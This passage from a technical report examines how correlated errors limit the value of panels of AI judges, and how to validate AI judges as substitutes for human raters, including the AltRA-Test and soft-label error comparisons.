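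The cost of this dependence follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each of $n$ votes misses the population share by an error with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of the votes then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[nv+n(n-1)\rho v\big]=\frac{v}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent votes would give $v/n$. The correlated votes are therefore worth only

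$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, however many models the developer adds:

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 4 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

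The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven developers as judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

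On two similar datasets, the nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes. The figures for people on the three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8. People are not fully independent on this measure either, because they tend to miss the majority label on the same contested items. But contested items explain little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

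The result also held for pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the panel was worth 2.0 votes. Kohli did not test PersonalLLM's reward models, and newer models have since replaced all nine judges, so 0.39 is only a rough guide to other panels. If 0.39 did apply to another panel, a developer would need six models to match two independent raters.

Dependence between models makes their votes match even where people disagree. If people are evenly split on a comparison, two independent raters differ half the time, but two model votes with a correlation of 0.39 differ only 30% of the time. Using the models' rate of disagreement to estimate the population's would therefore make people look more united than they are.

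A bias shared by the reward models also limits accuracy. Suppose people are evenly divided between a long and a short response, but each reward model has an 80% chance of scoring the long one higher. Even with unlimited models, the soft label would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, a squared error of 0.09. Three human votes would give a more accurate estimate on average.

### Asking a language model for the split

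A language model could predict a panel's vote directly, which would save paying for the panel. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models were asked for the majority label, a list of individual votes or a soft label on three datasets of hateful, offensive or abusive language.

When asked for a soft label, the models tended to default to splits of 90/10 or 80/20, and when asked for individual votes, they often predicted unanimous ones. Asking for a single answer and using the probability the model assigned to it generally worked better. This method gave the best results without examples, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions that is zero for a perfect match) of 0.19 on hate speech and 0.14 on the other two datasets.

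Muscato and colleagues also report beating the best earlier system on offensive language, with a cross-entropy of 0.24 against 0.47. The 0.24 looks too low. The five raters were unanimous on only 42% of the tweets in this dataset, and any disagreement among five raters gives an entropy of at least 0.50 in natural logarithms. If the test tweets are typical, even perfect predictions would have a cross-entropy of about 0.29, so the two results may not use the same formula.

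Leonardelli and colleagues' 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition had separate tasks for predicting the soft label and predicting each rater's answer. In one dataset, about five raters judged whether each social media reply was ironic. The best system's soft labels were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common distribution. Part of this error is sampling noise, since even a correct prediction of 70% would miss the share among five raters by 17 points on average. For individual answers, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

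Systems did much better when the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. On the paraphrase dataset, the best system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for always predicting the most common rating.

The three leading systems first predicted each rater's answers, then combined the predictions into soft labels. Examples of each rater's past answers produced large gains in the overall winner, while demographic information made almost no difference. A developer must already have answers from several raters to imitate them this way. The competition tested only raters who appeared in the training data, so it doesn't show whether a system can imitate new people. None of the four datasets contained preferences between AI responses.

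*Judging with Confidence* does use such preferences. It compares several ways of getting a predicted share from Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.126 |
| Share of 10 repeated answers | 0.125 |
| Share of 30 repeated answers | 0.122 |
| Probability the model assigns to its answer | 0.116 |
| The same probability, rescaled on separate data | 0.084 |
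| Training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each | 0.097 |
| Training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each | 0.076 |

Tripling the number of repeated answers barely helped, because they all came from one model and shared its biases. The best method used single votes on many prompts, but it also used reinforcement learning, whereas the ten-vote method used ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the additional prompts.

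The votes came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, because the researchers found too few datasets with several raters. The table shows that a model can learn to predict how another model's votes split. The researchers also tested against human judgements, using 1,000 comparisons each judged by three experts, but they checked only whether the model picked the majority's choice. The best versions did so about 73% of the time.

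The order of the responses also affected the predictions. Swapping the two responses changed which one the stated confidence favoured in 27% of cases for Gemma and in half of cases for Qwen-2.5-7B, another small model. Training on single votes reduced both figures to about 10%.

### Why validation needs several people

An AI judge that agrees with 70% of single human votes may be as good as another person or much worse. To find out which, a developer needs to know how often two people agree on the same comparisons.

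Comparing an AI judge with human raters can be unfair even when there are several raters. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.4, had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human votes, while pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.724. The paper concludes that the judge reached 67% of human agreement. But agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person. If both verdicts are equally common and every item is equally contested, experts with a kappa of 0.724 among themselves would have a kappa of about 0.85 with the majority of a large panel, and the judge's 0.48 is only 56% of that.

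A similar problem affects *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which measures human disagreement by the average distance between two raters but a model's disagreement by its distance from the human mean. If two people rate a pair of code snippets 2 and 5, their disagreement is 3. A model that also answers 5 has a disagreement of 1.5, although it agrees exactly with one person and is as far from the other as the two people are from each other. The researchers also point out that a model with a consistent bias can match the human median by accident.

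How reliable an AI judge appears also depends on which comparisons and raters are used to test it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and agreed unanimously on about a quarter of the turns. An AI judge's performance depended heavily on how much people agreed, so testing it only on unanimous cases would overstate its reliability. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreements between pools of raters on individual items, and therefore measures AI judges against each pool separately.

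### The AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a formal test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. Earlier tests required the same people to rate every item, which rules out most preference datasets. The AltRA-Test requires at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, and draw three human labels for each.
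2. Make a copy of the data in which the AI judge's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, $1-\alpha$.

On MultiPref, the human alpha was 0.28, so the allowed loss was about 0.07. Putting Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel raised alpha to 0.33, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered it to 0.12, a much larger loss than allowed. Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 if each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

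An AI judge can pass the AltRA-Test and still distort soft labels. Suppose 75% of people prefer the more popular response in every comparison, so alpha is 0.25, and the judge always picks that response. Replacing one of three human votes with the judge's raises alpha to about 0.42, and the judge passes easily. But the popular response's average share of the votes also rises, from 75% to 83%. In the real tests, 49 of the 71 passing judges raised agreement.

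The researchers designed the test for projects that want one label per item, and they offer two variants for projects that want to preserve disagreement. One variant also fails a judge that raises agreement too much, which would exclude the judge in the example. The other variant runs the test separately for each group of raters. On DICES, four models passed with all raters together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, though a model can also fail this kind of test because there is too little data to establish a pass.

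Neither variant tests whether a judge predicts the right share for each comparison, because the judge gives only one label per item. For soft labels, a developer can measure this on a random sample of comparisons with at least two human votes. The developer can then subtract the estimated noise floor from the measured error, as described earlier, to estimate the substitute's real error.

We can convert this error into an equivalent number of human raters. If people agree 72% of the time, as the labellers of Reddit summaries did, a single vote has an average squared error of 0.14. Suppose an AI judge has a measured error of 0.12 against soft labels from two raters. Noise in those labels accounts for 0.07 of that, which leaves a real error of 0.05. The judge's prediction is therefore as accurate as the average of 2.8 human votes.

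However, matching one vote is not enough. In randomly ordered comparisons with this level of agreement, always predicting 0.5 has an error of 0.11, which makes it worth 1.3 votes even though it can't identify which comparisons divide people. A developer should require a substitute to beat that constant by a clear margin and repeat the check for each type of prompt, because a judge that predicts opinion well on coding questions may fail on personal advice.
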